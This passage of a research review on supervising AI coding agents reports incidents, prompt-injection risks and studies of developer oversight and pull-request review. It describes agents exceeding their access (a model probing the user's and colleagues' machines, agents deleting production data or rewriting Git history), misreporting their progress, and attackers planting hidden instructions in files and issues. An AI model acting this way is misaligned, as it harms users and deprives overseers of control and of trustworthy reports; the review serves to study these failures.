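After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of the model, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because steps that look acceptable individually can add up to something the user would refuse. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

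OpenAI then recreated a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model explored its user's other machines without a good reason and tried to reach some of the user's colleagues' machines. OpenAI restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no further serious circumvention. It published no detection rates, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the result.

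### Prompt injection

The benchmark's instructions were harmless and meant for ordinary participants, yet the model followed them over its user's request. In prompt injection, attackers exploit the same weakness deliberately. A model receives the user's request, the project's files and the output of its tools as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell a genuine instruction from one an attacker planted in a file, a web page or a bug report. An agent that follows a planted instruction may use its legitimate access for the attacker's purposes.

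Planted instructions often reach an in-editor assistant through a project that the developer downloads. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) acknowledges that both assistants were vulnerable to such instructions. An attack required an open chat session and access to a malicious file, but the assistant could run some commands on that file without asking the developer. Invisible characters could sometimes disguise the instructions, so a developer who opened the file might still have missed them.

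AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a more conventional flaw in the software behind Amazon Q's editor plugins. If a developer opened a malicious project and agreed to trust it, commands in the project's configuration files could run automatically. The attack did not require a model to misinterpret anything, but the commands again ran on the developer's own machine, which may also hold private files, saved passwords and other clients' code.

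A remote agent is more exposed to strangers' writing than one on a developer's laptop. Anyone can usually open an issue on a public repository, and an agent set to start work on each new issue may read it before anyone on the team does. GitHub's cloud agent ignores comments from people without write permission, but a maintainer can still assign it an issue that a stranger wrote, and it may read a dependency's documentation or a web page while working. There may be nobody watching to notice if it starts doing something unrelated. However, a hijacked agent on a temporary machine with one repository can steal or destroy less than one on a laptop.

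### How far damage can spread

A local agent without a sandbox can access well beyond its working folder. Crane's agent was working on staging, but a token on the same machine gave it access to production. What a remote agent can access depends mostly on the credentials and network access the team gives it.

Suppose a local agent fixing the date bug tries to check its work against real invoices, and the password for the live database is in a settings file on the laptop. A mistaken command could change customers' records before the developer reads any diff. A remote agent with only the repository and some invented invoices could at worst produce a bad branch, which the reviewer would reject. But if the team puts the live password in the remote environment so that tests run on realistic data, the remote agent can do the same damage, probably with nobody watching.

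Supervision mainly helps with slow or visible mistakes, such as the duplicates Grigorev noticed. It helps less when one command does all the damage or the command looks reasonable. Then the damage depends on what the agent can reach and whether somebody can reverse its actions, as Railway's 48-hour delay now allows. Neither a delay nor a backup can retrieve published text or a stolen password, though a team can replace the password.

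### Why incidents give no rates

These cases show how agents can fail, and sometimes which safeguard was missing, but not how often agents fail or which arrangement is safer. Working that out would require the number of sessions in each arrangement, with similar tasks and access, and the number that caused harm, and neither figure is public.

The known cases are also unrepresentative. Lemkin and Crane publicised their losses on social media, Grigorev wrote a detailed account, and OpenAI published its own. The Kiro incident became public about two months later through unnamed employees. Companies have little reason to announce a deletion they reversed before customers noticed. Collections of incidents have the same bias. The AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from the public, documents the Replit case with a press report, The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's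 production database* (2025).

Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Outsiders cannot check this without published counts of mistakes in work done with and without the tools. Few of the incidents in this section involve remote agents, which may be because developers use them less often or give them less access to live systems, rather than because they are safer.

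## What do developers catch while an agent is working?

To catch a mistake, a developer working alongside an agent has to notice that something is wrong, diagnose it, get it corrected and check the correction, and can fail at any of these steps. With the date bug, the developer might watch the agent make every date day-first and not notice a problem. They might notice a wrong date on an American invoice but blame the customer's typing. Or they might ask for a fix and accept it because the tests pass, even though no test includes an American date.

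Session logs show what developers objected to, but not what they overlooked. Experiments with planted defects can measure what people overlook, though only on short, artificial tasks.

### What developers object to

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public repositories, about 12,200 in an editor and 8,300 in a terminal. The researchers counted an episode as "misalignment" only when the developer pushed back in the conversation, for example by correcting the agent or reporting that its code failed. A language model searched each session for such episodes, and a second pass discarded almost half of them because the log did not support them, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

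The table shows how often each type of misalignment occurred. An episode can belong to more than one type.

| What the agent did | All episodes | Editor | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38% | 32% | 49% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% | 28% | 24% |
| Misreported its own progress | 23% | 20% | 27% |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% | 23% | 8% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 12% | 13% | 9% |
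| Did more than the developer asked | 10% | 12% | 8% |
| Ran a malformed or misdirected command | 3% | 2% | 4% |

When agents didn't follow instructions, the results ranged from mildly irritating to dangerous. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them to stop. One turned a minimal database change into a full migration. When agents misread a request, they had usually made a plausible guess, such as building a page that scrolls endlessly when the developer wanted numbered pages.

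Misreported progress is a particular problem for supervision because a developer who relies on the agent's summary may have no reason to look further. Agents claimed that a feature worked or that tests had passed, but the developer's next message showed otherwise. In over a quarter of these episodes, the agent had also broken an instruction, typically while reporting that it had met the developer's condition.

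In 90.5% of the episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. Eleven episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as an agent rewriting the Git history and deleting uncommitted work. These proportions are rough, because the model's severity grades matched the human experts' only 64% of the time.

The logs rarely show how an episode ended. Among the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, 91% ended with the agent fixing the problem after the developer pushed back, 6% with the developer taking over, and 3% with the agent correcting itself. The last figure is low partly because the study doesn't count an episode if the agent repairs its mistake before anyone objects. The study also leaves out mistakes that developers fix by hand without comment.

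If one session contained misalignment, the next session in the same repository also did 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without it. Agents may have repeated mistakes that the developer had already corrected, or some projects may be harder than others.

Developers objected more often per message in an editor than in a terminal. This could mean that agents made more mistakes in editors or that developers watched more closely. Damage in terminal sessions more often affected the shared project (31% of damaging episodes, against 13% in editors), for example through a commit to the wrong branch. It also reached external systems more often (8% against 2%). The two groups used different agents for different tasks, so the setting may not explain these gaps.

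From February 2025 to April 2026, the rate of misalignment per message fell, but agents violating instructions or misreporting progress made up a growing share of the remaining cases. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code more readily than following instructions or reporting honestly, which are harder to measure. They also argue that developers have kept agents' mistakes from spreading, and doubt that developers can keep doing so as agents work longer in the background.

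### How often developers step in

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of an agent's work developers keep. Its data come from open-source developers who installed a tool that records agent sessions and links them to commits. Tang and colleagues drew more than a quarter of their sessions from the same collection, so the two studies are not independent.

The April 2026 release covered about 6,000 command-line sessions, and 44% of the code that agents wrote reached a commit. By September the collection had grown to almost 18,000 sessions, and the share had risen to 59%. Agents may not have improved by that much, because the sample also changed. The number of repositories rose from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%.

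The measure counts every line an agent produces, including lines it later replaces. In the September data, agents overwrote about 8% of their own lines, and developers deleted or left out another 30%. Some of that code was probably wrong, but developers may also have changed their minds about a feature. But the collection may omit sessions that developers abandoned without committing anything, which would make agents look more successful than they were.

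In Claude Code sessions, developers pushed back after about 46% of prompts, according to labels assigned by a language model, but interrupted the agent in only about 4.5% of turns. (A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a prompt and replying.) The agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. So developers raised most objections after the agent had finished a turn. They often had little time to object sooner, since the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and 90% took less than a minute and a half. However, 0.1% of turns lasted 55 minutes or more.

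Developers interrupted agents unusually often just after the agent had finished a plan. Finishing the plan and preparing to start work was the agent's last action in about 15% of interrupted turns, but it accounted for only 0.1% of all actions. This fits Anthropic's finding that users reject plans far more often than individual commands. A plan is short, and rejecting it takes less work than undoing finished code.

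Developers can object often without inspecting the code carefully. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, which Baumann and colleagues call "vibe coding". Developers pushed back about as often in these sessions as in others, but kept 65% of the agent's lines, compared with 56% when they wrote some of the code themselves. The researchers cannot tell whether they kept more because the agent's output was better or because they were less strict.

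A security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in the vibe-coded commits, compared with 0.15 in the collaborative ones and 0.12 in code written entirely by people. This suggests that developers objected to behaviour they could see but missed flaws that did not show when they ran the program. But the sessions involved different projects and tasks, and scanners can raise false alarms.

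Anthropic's data from early 2026 show that Claude Code users give the agent more autonomy as they gain experience, but also interrupt it more often. New users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by around 750 sessions the rate exceeded 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to around 9%. According to Anthropic, new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and intervene when something goes wrong.

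Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) adds that part of the change may reflect users adjusting the manual default to suit their preferences. People who complete 750 sessions may also differ from those who stop after 20. The figures predate auto mode becoming the default. A higher interruption rate shows that experienced users step in more often, but it doesn't show whether they do so in time or what they miss.

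### When developers do their checking

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025. All used agents at least weekly, and most had seven or more years of programming experience. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

The developers did much of their supervision before the agent wrote any code. Some maintained a file of instructions about the repository or listed commands the agent must never run. Others accepted the default settings. Many then drafted a plan with the agent, broke the work into small pieces that they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the most important lines themselves. One said he had learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave everything to the agent, because it made a technical decision in one part of a project and forgot it hours later.

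The developers rarely watched the agent live. Most never deliberately read its reasoning as it worked, and those who looked usually skimmed. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this was partly because the tasks were small and finished quickly, so waiting for the result was easier. The developers relied instead on rough warning signs, such as an unusually long run or a conversation that had gone on for half an hour.

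Even when developers noticed a problem during a run, they found it hard to correct. One reported that giving the agent better information did not get it back on track, so they had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Developers also could not always rely on an agent's account of its own reasoning to find the cause. Another developer estimated that it was wrong about 10% of the time, and said it sounded just as confident when it was wrong.

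Developers did most of their checking after the run, by reading the diff, running tests or trying the program. This was tiring because they had not written the code and there was so much of it. If they asked for a fix, they felt they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else. One developer working on a large system read and approved every line because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the system worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype.

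To cope with the volume, the developers took four shortcuts:

- they treated a good plan as evidence that the agent had followed it;
- they accepted passing tests as proof that the code was correct;
- they skimmed summaries, function names or diagrams for anything odd;
- they trusted the agent when they did not know the language or library.

These shortcuts are sensible when mistakes do little harm and the tests are good. They fail when the agent departs from the plan or when no test covers the requirement it misunderstood. The interviews can't show how often that happened, because developers described their own habits and nobody compared those accounts with their code. They also reveal little about supervising long tasks, which these developers seldom delegated.

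### An experiment with hidden defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people find mistakes that nothing on the screen reveals. The researchers asked 36 participants to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct program, one with a visible failure and one with a silent defect, and the order varied between participants.

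The program with a silent defect passed the supplied tests but broke a less obvious requirement. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functionality. Before handing over the code, participants could read and edit it, run it with their own inputs and question the agent.

In one task, the agent had to total a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal it.

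The table shows how far participants got in the 71 silent-defect tasks with a recorded outcome.

| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the supplied tests | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect | 10 | 18 |

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects, two of them without following this sequence. In 34 of the 43 failures, they never produced evidence of the defect. They relied on the supplied tests, made a general check such as asking the agent to look over its work, or tested the wrong risk. In five more, they had the evidence on screen but misinterpreted it. In the last four, they recognised the defect but handed over code that still contained it. Participants therefore failed mostly because they didn't notice the defects,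 though almost all of them had checked something.

In 34 of the 43 failures, participants still rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair, so this doesn't prove that slower checking finds more defects. Participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing in successful tasks, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

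Python beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the beginner group had only six people and the advanced group seven. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Participants recognised many more of the defects in the second round because their checks were better, although they went beyond the supplied tests equally often in both rounds. Before the second round, they had seen how their first three programs performed. One participant said that an unexpected failure had made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Practice may also have helped, and the study cannot separate its effect from that of the feedback. Developers at work seldom learn so quickly which defects they missed.

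A visible failure may also have made people more careful, but only briefly. When the silent defect came right after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a correct program came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive.

The experiment is better evidence of where checking fails than of how often professional developers miss bugs, because the success rates depend heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed 75% of the refund defects but only 8% of those in another task. They also worked on unfamiliar, low-stakes problems, and one said they would have checked a serious task more thoroughly.

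### Presence and attention

An agent can produce code much faster than a person can understand it. A 20-second turn may change several files, and the developer has to decide whether to read them or make the next request. On a longer run, the tool shows a stream of commands and explanations, most of them routine. Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular AI users about their habits, and one described scrolling through YouTube while Codex worked. Another checked a few functions of the finished program without reading the code.

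Passing tests give people a reason to stop looking for errors. On the date bug, telling the agent to "check your work" might only lead it to run the old tests again. The developer needs to think of an American invoice dated 03/04/2026 and confirm that the program reads it as 4 March. Somebody new to the project could watch every step without thinking of this case, because it comes from knowing the customers.

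Delegation can also weaken the knowledge developers need to supervise an agent. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a "cognitive debt" that builds up when developers accept changes without working out how they fit the project. Even if each change is acceptable, the next one becomes harder to judge.

Chou and colleagues tried to counter this with an interface that maps the project's main functions and highlights the parts the agent has changed. Eight developers used the map and eight used only a chat panel to complete three successive tasks. The two groups had similar overall scores on a comprehension test. Those with the map better understood how the parts were related and trusted the agent less, but found the work more mentally demanding. The results are tentative because the groups were small, but they suggest that a better display can direct developers' attention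 to the right place without doing the thinking for them.

### Whether supervised work saves time

Early evidence suggested that prompting, waiting and checking could take more time than the agent saved. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with experienced open-source developers from February to June 2025. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose whether AI was allowed for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The figure covers the whole task, so it doesn't show how much of the delay came from supervision.

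That trial is now mainly of historical interest. Agents such as Claude Code and Codex spread among open-source developers during 2025, and METR began a second experiment that August. It included 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the returning developers' task times by 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For new recruits the estimate was a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase, so both results are consistent with no effect.

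METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and the pay had dropped from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One admitted avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The experiment therefore missed many tasks where AI might have helped most. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but says its data are very weak evidence of how much more.

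METR also had trouble measuring time in the second experiment. Some participants worked on an unrelated task while they waited for an agent, and METR does not trust the timings of those who ran several agents at once. These developers were at their own machines, but nobody was watching the agent while they worked on something else.

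## What happens when a task is unclear and nobody is watching?

Developers who work with an agent in an editor seldom describe the whole task at the start. In *Programming by Chat*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 74,998 messages that 899 developers sent to Cursor and GitHub Copilot, in 11,579 sessions from 1,300 public repositories. A language model labelled each message by purpose, sometimes with more than one label. Only 6% of the messages asked for something new, 25% asked the agent to adjust or refine code, and 7% concerned code that ran but didn't do what the developer wanted. A third of the messages were 50 characters or shorter, such as "Nope, still gray."

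Developers sent these follow-ups either because the agent had misunderstood them or because their own requirements had changed. A more careful first message can prevent some misunderstandings, but it can't include decisions the developer hasn't made yet. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) looks at 34 tasks that continued over more than one session. In 33 of the 40 later sessions, the developer added to or changed the requirements.

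A remote agent that receives one written issue starts without any of this, so whoever assigns it the date bug has to remember to mention the American customers in the issue.

The editor data may overstate the difficulty. About two-thirds of the repositories had a single contributor, who had no colleagues to write for, whereas teams may be used to writing fuller issues. More than half of the sessions also had three messages or fewer, so many requests needed little discussion, although some developers continued in a new session.

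### What agents do with missing information

Researchers measure how much an unclear request affects agents' performance by removing details from a task that agents can solve and comparing the results. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) did this with 500 real GitHub issues. Agents received the full issue, a vague summary, or the summary with an instruction to question a simulated user. The simulated user was another language model that had the full issue.

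Asking questions recovered much of the lost performance. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many issues when it had the summary and could ask questions as it did with the full text, compared with 54% for the weaker Llama 3.1. But the models rarely asked unless the researchers pushed them to. When the instructions simply told them to ask if something was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions on 44% of the vague issues, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked any. With stronger encouragement, Claude's share fell to 18%, but Qwen still never asked.

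Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations, tested newer models in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026). Each of their 150 coding tasks had several gaps, typically three to five, such as two conflicting requirements or an unstated value to use when a parser fails. Agents could ask a simulated colleague questions, but it answered only those about the gaps. In the table, success means solving a task in at least one of three attempts.

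| Model | Success with all the information | Success when the agent had to ask | Share of gaps it resolved by asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67% | 2% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 35% |

The success rates in the third column make the problem look worse than it is in everyday work, because the researchers kept only tasks that agents could almost never solve without asking, and missing one gap was enough to fail. The last column is more informative, and shows that agents resolved between a quarter and just over a third of the gaps. They usually filled the rest with a plausible guess. When the researchers trained a smaller model to ask better questions, it solved more tasks, so the habit can be changed.

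The damage is easier or harder to see depending on what the request leaves out. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 practical tasks, such as setting folder permissions and writing reports from access logs, and made the goal, context or constraints vague or removed them. They then ran five models in four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. An unclear goal lowered the completion rate by 57 percentage points. Part of that drop came from agents that sensibly stopped to ask questions, which the researchers never answered.

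Unclear constraints lowered completion by only 2 points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73 points. Some of that drop was unavoidable, since an agent can't know a rule that nobody has told it. For a remote agent's reviewer, unclear constraints are the more dangerous gap because the work looks finished. Suppose the date issue doesn't mention that invoices already paid must keep their stored dates. The agent might correct the parser, also change the dates on paid invoices, and return a pull request that passes every test.

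Unclear instructions also cause problems in live sessions. In the misalignment study described earlier, Tang and colleagues traced 44% of misread requests to a gap in the developer's instructions, but the developer was present and could object.

### How errors add up over a long run

A wrong guess does more harm on a long run because the agent builds on it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a task takes 30 steps and each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error that the agent doesn't fix itself. If the steps are independent, the chance that the whole task is right is 0.97³⁰, or about 40%. If a developer watches and catches four in five of these errors, the chance of a surviving error falls to 0.6% per step, and the chance that the whole task is right rises to about 83%.

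Automatic tests narrow the difference. In the table, the developer catches four-fifths of whatever the tests miss.

| Share of errors the tests catch | Nobody watching | Developer watching |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 83% |
| Half | 64% | 91% |
| Four-fifths | 83% | 96% |

Better self-correction has the same effect as better tests. If an agent fixed half of the errors it now leaves behind, the unwatched figure would rise from 40% to 64%.

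Four in five is probably too high an estimate for the developer. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed about two in five of the silent defects. Those defects were in whole programs rather than single steps, but at that rate the watched run without tests would be right only 58% of the time.

The steps of a real task are not independent, so one misunderstanding at the start can spoil ten later steps. If the average error rate stays the same, this clustering means that more runs have no errors, but the runs with errors need more repair. Tests and code review can also miss the same mistake. An agent that reads every date as day-first will write tests that expect day-first dates, and a developer who has never seen an American invoice may approve them.

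Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, measured how errors accumulate in practice. Each of their 61 tasks adds a feature to an existing project in two to eight stages, and every stage has to keep the earlier ones working. Across 12 recent models, 11.4% of the requirements that had worked failed at a later check. When a stage failed its checks, the agent received a report of the problem and had up to two more attempts, but it got everything working in only 15.4% of cases. Telling an agent that something is broken is therefore much less reliable than the calculation assumes, because the calculation counts every error the developer catches as fixed.

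### Substitutes for conversation

Feng and colleagues compared three arrangements on the same tasks, and writing a complete specification before the agent started produced the worst results.

| How the agent received the requirements | Average of 12 models | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| All at the start, in one session | 40% | 59% |
| In stages | 52% | 69% |
| In stages, with reports of failures | 64% | 72% |

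The final requirements and tests were identical in all three. Stages let the agent concentrate on one thing at a time, but they also gave it more turns, which may explain part of the gain. Most of the researchers work at Tencent, and two of its models were among the 12. A team can copy the staged approach with a remote agent by splitting a feature into several small issues. Somebody then has to check each result before assigning the next issue, so delegation saves the developer less time.

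#### Written plans

Another option is a written plan that the developer approves before any editing begins, as in Claude Code's plan mode. The best evidence for this comes from research on timing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) took tasks with missing details from *LHAW* (2026), a method for removing chosen information from long tasks, and supplied the missing detail at different points of the run.

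On tasks that involved calling various software tools, agents succeeded 40% of the time without the missing goal and 80% with it from the start. They succeeded 78% of the time if they received the goal a tenth of the way through, and 50% if they received it at three-tenths. By seven-tenths, receiving it no longer helped. Details about inputs, such as which data source to use, were useful until about halfway. On the 18 coding tasks, messages could help later than that, at least when they supplied missing constraints. Agents that received one nine-tenths of the way through succeeded 68% of the time, against 56% with no message. These figures also count a task as solved if one of three attempts succeeds.

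Asking developers to approve a plan lets them correct a misunderstood goal when it is easiest to fix, and Claude Code's users often reject plans. But the agent needs to explore its environment before it plans. In Trinh and colleagues' tests on database queries, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps by asking questions if it could explore the database, and 11% if it had only the task description. Even a well-researched plan will miss problems that appear once the work is under way.

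A plan also gives the developer more to check. In their study of editor sessions, Tang and colleagues point out that the developer must judge whether the plan reflects what they wanted and then whether the agent followed it.

#### Instruction files

Many teams explain how the project works in a repository file for agents, so nobody has to repeat it in each issue. For the invoicing program, the file might include the rules that date formats follow the customer's country and that paid invoices must never change. Such constraints are worth writing down because the agents in AM-Bench often broke rules that they had not been told clearly.

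The evidence for the files themselves is less direct. They can supply the unwritten project knowledge whose absence hindered the Cursor users in Kumar and colleagues' study, but an agent may not follow them. One developer in the editor sessions asked why the agent was ignoring the preferences file, and the most common complaint in the misalignment study was that the agent had broken an instruction. A developer working in an editor can repeat the rule, whereas a remote agent may finish the task without following it.

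#### Acceptance tests

An acceptance test is code that checks whether the finished change does what it must. For the date bug, the developer could add two sample invoices dated 03/04/2026, one American and one British, and require the program to read the dates as 4 March and 3 April respectively. The mistaken first edit would then fail the test immediately, even if nobody was watching.

Feng and colleagues' results partly support this approach. Describing the failures from such tests to the agents raised their average success rate from 52% to 64%, although the agents didn't receive the tests themselves. A test helps only with requirements that somebody has thought of, so the developer still has to remember the American customers.

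#### Messages during a run

A developer can also correct a remote agent while it works, if the product allows it, but someone has to be following the run or the agent has to ask. Gulati and colleagues let three models ask questions in 300 sessions of simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude halfway through, which is late to clear up a misunderstood goal.

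Someone also has to be available to answer an agent's question. In an editor, the developer can answer in seconds. If a scheduled agent has a question at two in the morning, it can wait until the team arrives or continue on a guess. Waiting loses several hours of work, but a wrong guess loses those hours too and may also waste the reviewer's time.

### Tasks that lose little

Supporters of remote agents reply that plenty of work needs no conversation. In Sentry's *Shipping Features Without Writing Code*, a developer at the error-monitoring company describes asking a Cursor background agent to add C# support to an existing feature. The two-sentence request linked to a pull request the developer had written more than a year earlier. The agent followed the existing Ruby version, wrote a new parser and added tests. After one more short prompt, it added a switch to control the release.

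The developer gives four reasons why this worked:

- the task had a clear scope;
- the Ruby parser served as a model to copy;
- the new code did not touch the core of the product;
- the project already had tests whose pattern the agent could follow.

The request could be short because the old pull request contained most of the specification. The developer had also reorganised the code beforehand, and afterwards wrote extra tests and reviewed the result thoroughly. This is a single success. The same developer says background agents had previously seemed more trouble than they were worth, because writing a good enough prompt often took longer than doing the job.

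Constant steering also seems unnecessary in some editor sessions. Among the 4,864 sessions with at least four messages, Tang and colleagues identified a group of 460 in which the developer typically set out the task and its limits, then mostly told the agent to continue. A remote agent could probably have done much of that work, though the logs do not show how good the results were.

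## Who reviews a remote agent's pull request, and what does review catch?

The reviewer of a remote agent's pull request starts with a diff, the agent's description of the change and perhaps some test results. For the date bug, the diff might contain a single changed line in the parser. It would not show that the agent had considered and rejected a setting for each customer, or that it had assumed every invoice came from Britain. The reviewer may find some of this in the session log, if they check it. The agent may also misreport its work in the description.

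Large changes are even harder to review. Salesforce's *Scaling Code Reviews* describes senior engineers switching between several large AI-assisted changes every day. They had to read edits to unrelated files as one long list, which made it hard to see how the parts of a change fitted together.

Copilot can respond to a reviewer's comment with another commit, but some agents can't, according to *AIDev* (2026), which describes a dataset of agents' pull requests. When an agent can't, the reviewer has to fix the code or start a new task.

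With an in-editor assistant, the developer who wrote the prompts is the first reviewer and has usually seen at least some of the steps. A colleague may then review the change without knowing that an AI wrote part of it. Amplifying, which publishes an index of coding agents' output on public GitHub, cannot count the work of 13 of the 35 agents it tracks, because they work under the developer's own identity. Amplifying's *Methodology* adds that a squash merge, which combines a branch's commits into one, removes the marks that other agents leave. So nobody can count how often colleagues review such code, and the figures below cover only work that carries an agent's mark.

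### Recorded and missing reviews

On GitHub, a reviewer can submit a formal review that approves a pull request, requests changes or only comments. Someone who reads the diff and merges the pull request without submitting a review leaves no review record.

Most pull requests have no recorded review, whether an agent or a person wrote them. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) compared 7,122 agent pull requests from popular GitHub projects with 6,628 human ones, using data up to June 2025. There was no explicit review on 58% of the agent pull requests and 75% of the human ones. People alone reviewed 22% of the agent pull requests, and bots took part in reviewing another 20%. For human pull requests, the shares were 15% and 10%. Agent pull requests were therefore more likely to have a recorded review, perhaps because maintainers often merge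 their own changes, or those of colleagues they trust, without one.

Decision times varied widely between agents. The table shows the median hours from opening a pull request to merging or rejecting it, including any waiting, review and revision.

| Author | Hours until merged | Hours until rejected |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.9 | 27.6 |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Devin | 2.2 | 93.9 |
| Cursor | 2.4 | 1.1 |
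| Claude Code | 6.9 | 1.8 |
| GitHub Copilot | 17.2 | 4.6 |

Li and colleagues warn that Codex's 18 minutes could reflect superficial review as easily as confidence in the code. Some developers may also have checked the result in Codex before opening the pull request. Copilot's slow merges and quick rejections could mean reviewers struggled to validate its better attempts.

More recent data count only reviews by people. Amplifying samples merged agent pull requests and checks whether a human other than the author reviewed each one. Farrag (2026) notes in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* that Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own bot accounts, whereas Claude Code, Codex and most Cursor pull requests appear under the developer's account. Developers can therefore count as independent reviewers of work they asked Copilot to do, but not of work they asked Codex to do.

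The table covers projects that belong to an organisation or that at least ten users have starred (bookmarked). The earlier figures come from Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (7 May to 5 June 2026) and the later ones from its *Autonomy* (16 July to 14 August).

| Agent | Account that opens the pull request | Human reviewer, May–June | Human reviewer, July–August |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | The agent's | 78% | 80% |
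| Cursor | Mostly the developer's | 88% | 71% |
| Claude Code | The developer's | 33% | 44% |
| OpenAI Codex | The developer's | 39% | 32% |
| Devin | The agent's | 42% | 32% |

Whether an agent has its own account cannot explain all the differences, since Devin has one and still ranks at the bottom. Each row is based on a small sample, so a ten-point change between the two periods may mean little. Across all agents, the human-reviewed share was 56% in the first period and 46% in the second. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) puts it at 44% for a window ending in late August, although it also states that most merged agent work "still passes a human". Unreviewed work merged faster. Devin's pull requests took a median of 20 minutes to merge without a reviewer and 1.8 hours with one.

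### The 4.2% figure for Copilot

Amplifying's page on GitHub Copilot reported in October 2026 that a far lower share, 4.2%, of the Copilot agent's merged pull requests had a review record before merging. This figure comes from a weekly GitHub search and counts any formal review, including a bot's. The same page reports that people reviewed 64.2% of a sample of 120 merged Copilot pull requests, and 80.5% of those in the larger or organisation-owned projects.

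The figures look contradictory, because a person's review should appear as a record. They may differ partly because the search counts every merged pull request, while the sample caps how many can come from one project. A few projects that merge thousands of changes automatically would lower the search figure but barely affect the sample figure. The sample also dates from July and August. Amplifying counts a pull request as human-reviewed when a human reviewer "appears" on it, and doesn't specify whether that person must submit a review. Copilot requests its user's review at the end of each task, so unanswered requests could inflate the higher figure.

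The 4.2% is therefore a poor estimate of how often people check Copilot's work. It measures formal reviews across all the merged pull requests in GitHub's search results, many of which may come from personal projects with nobody else to review them.

### One person as requester and reviewer

Raida and Hou examined 25,264 agent pull requests from 2,361 popular projects, in a study summarised in Vaughan's *What 220,000 Pull Requests Reveal About Where Coding Agents Actually Excel* (2026). Most commonly, one person both reviewed and modified the agent's work, and review by several people was uncommon. Small projects, with one to five contributors, used agents for a larger share of their pull requests than bigger projects did.

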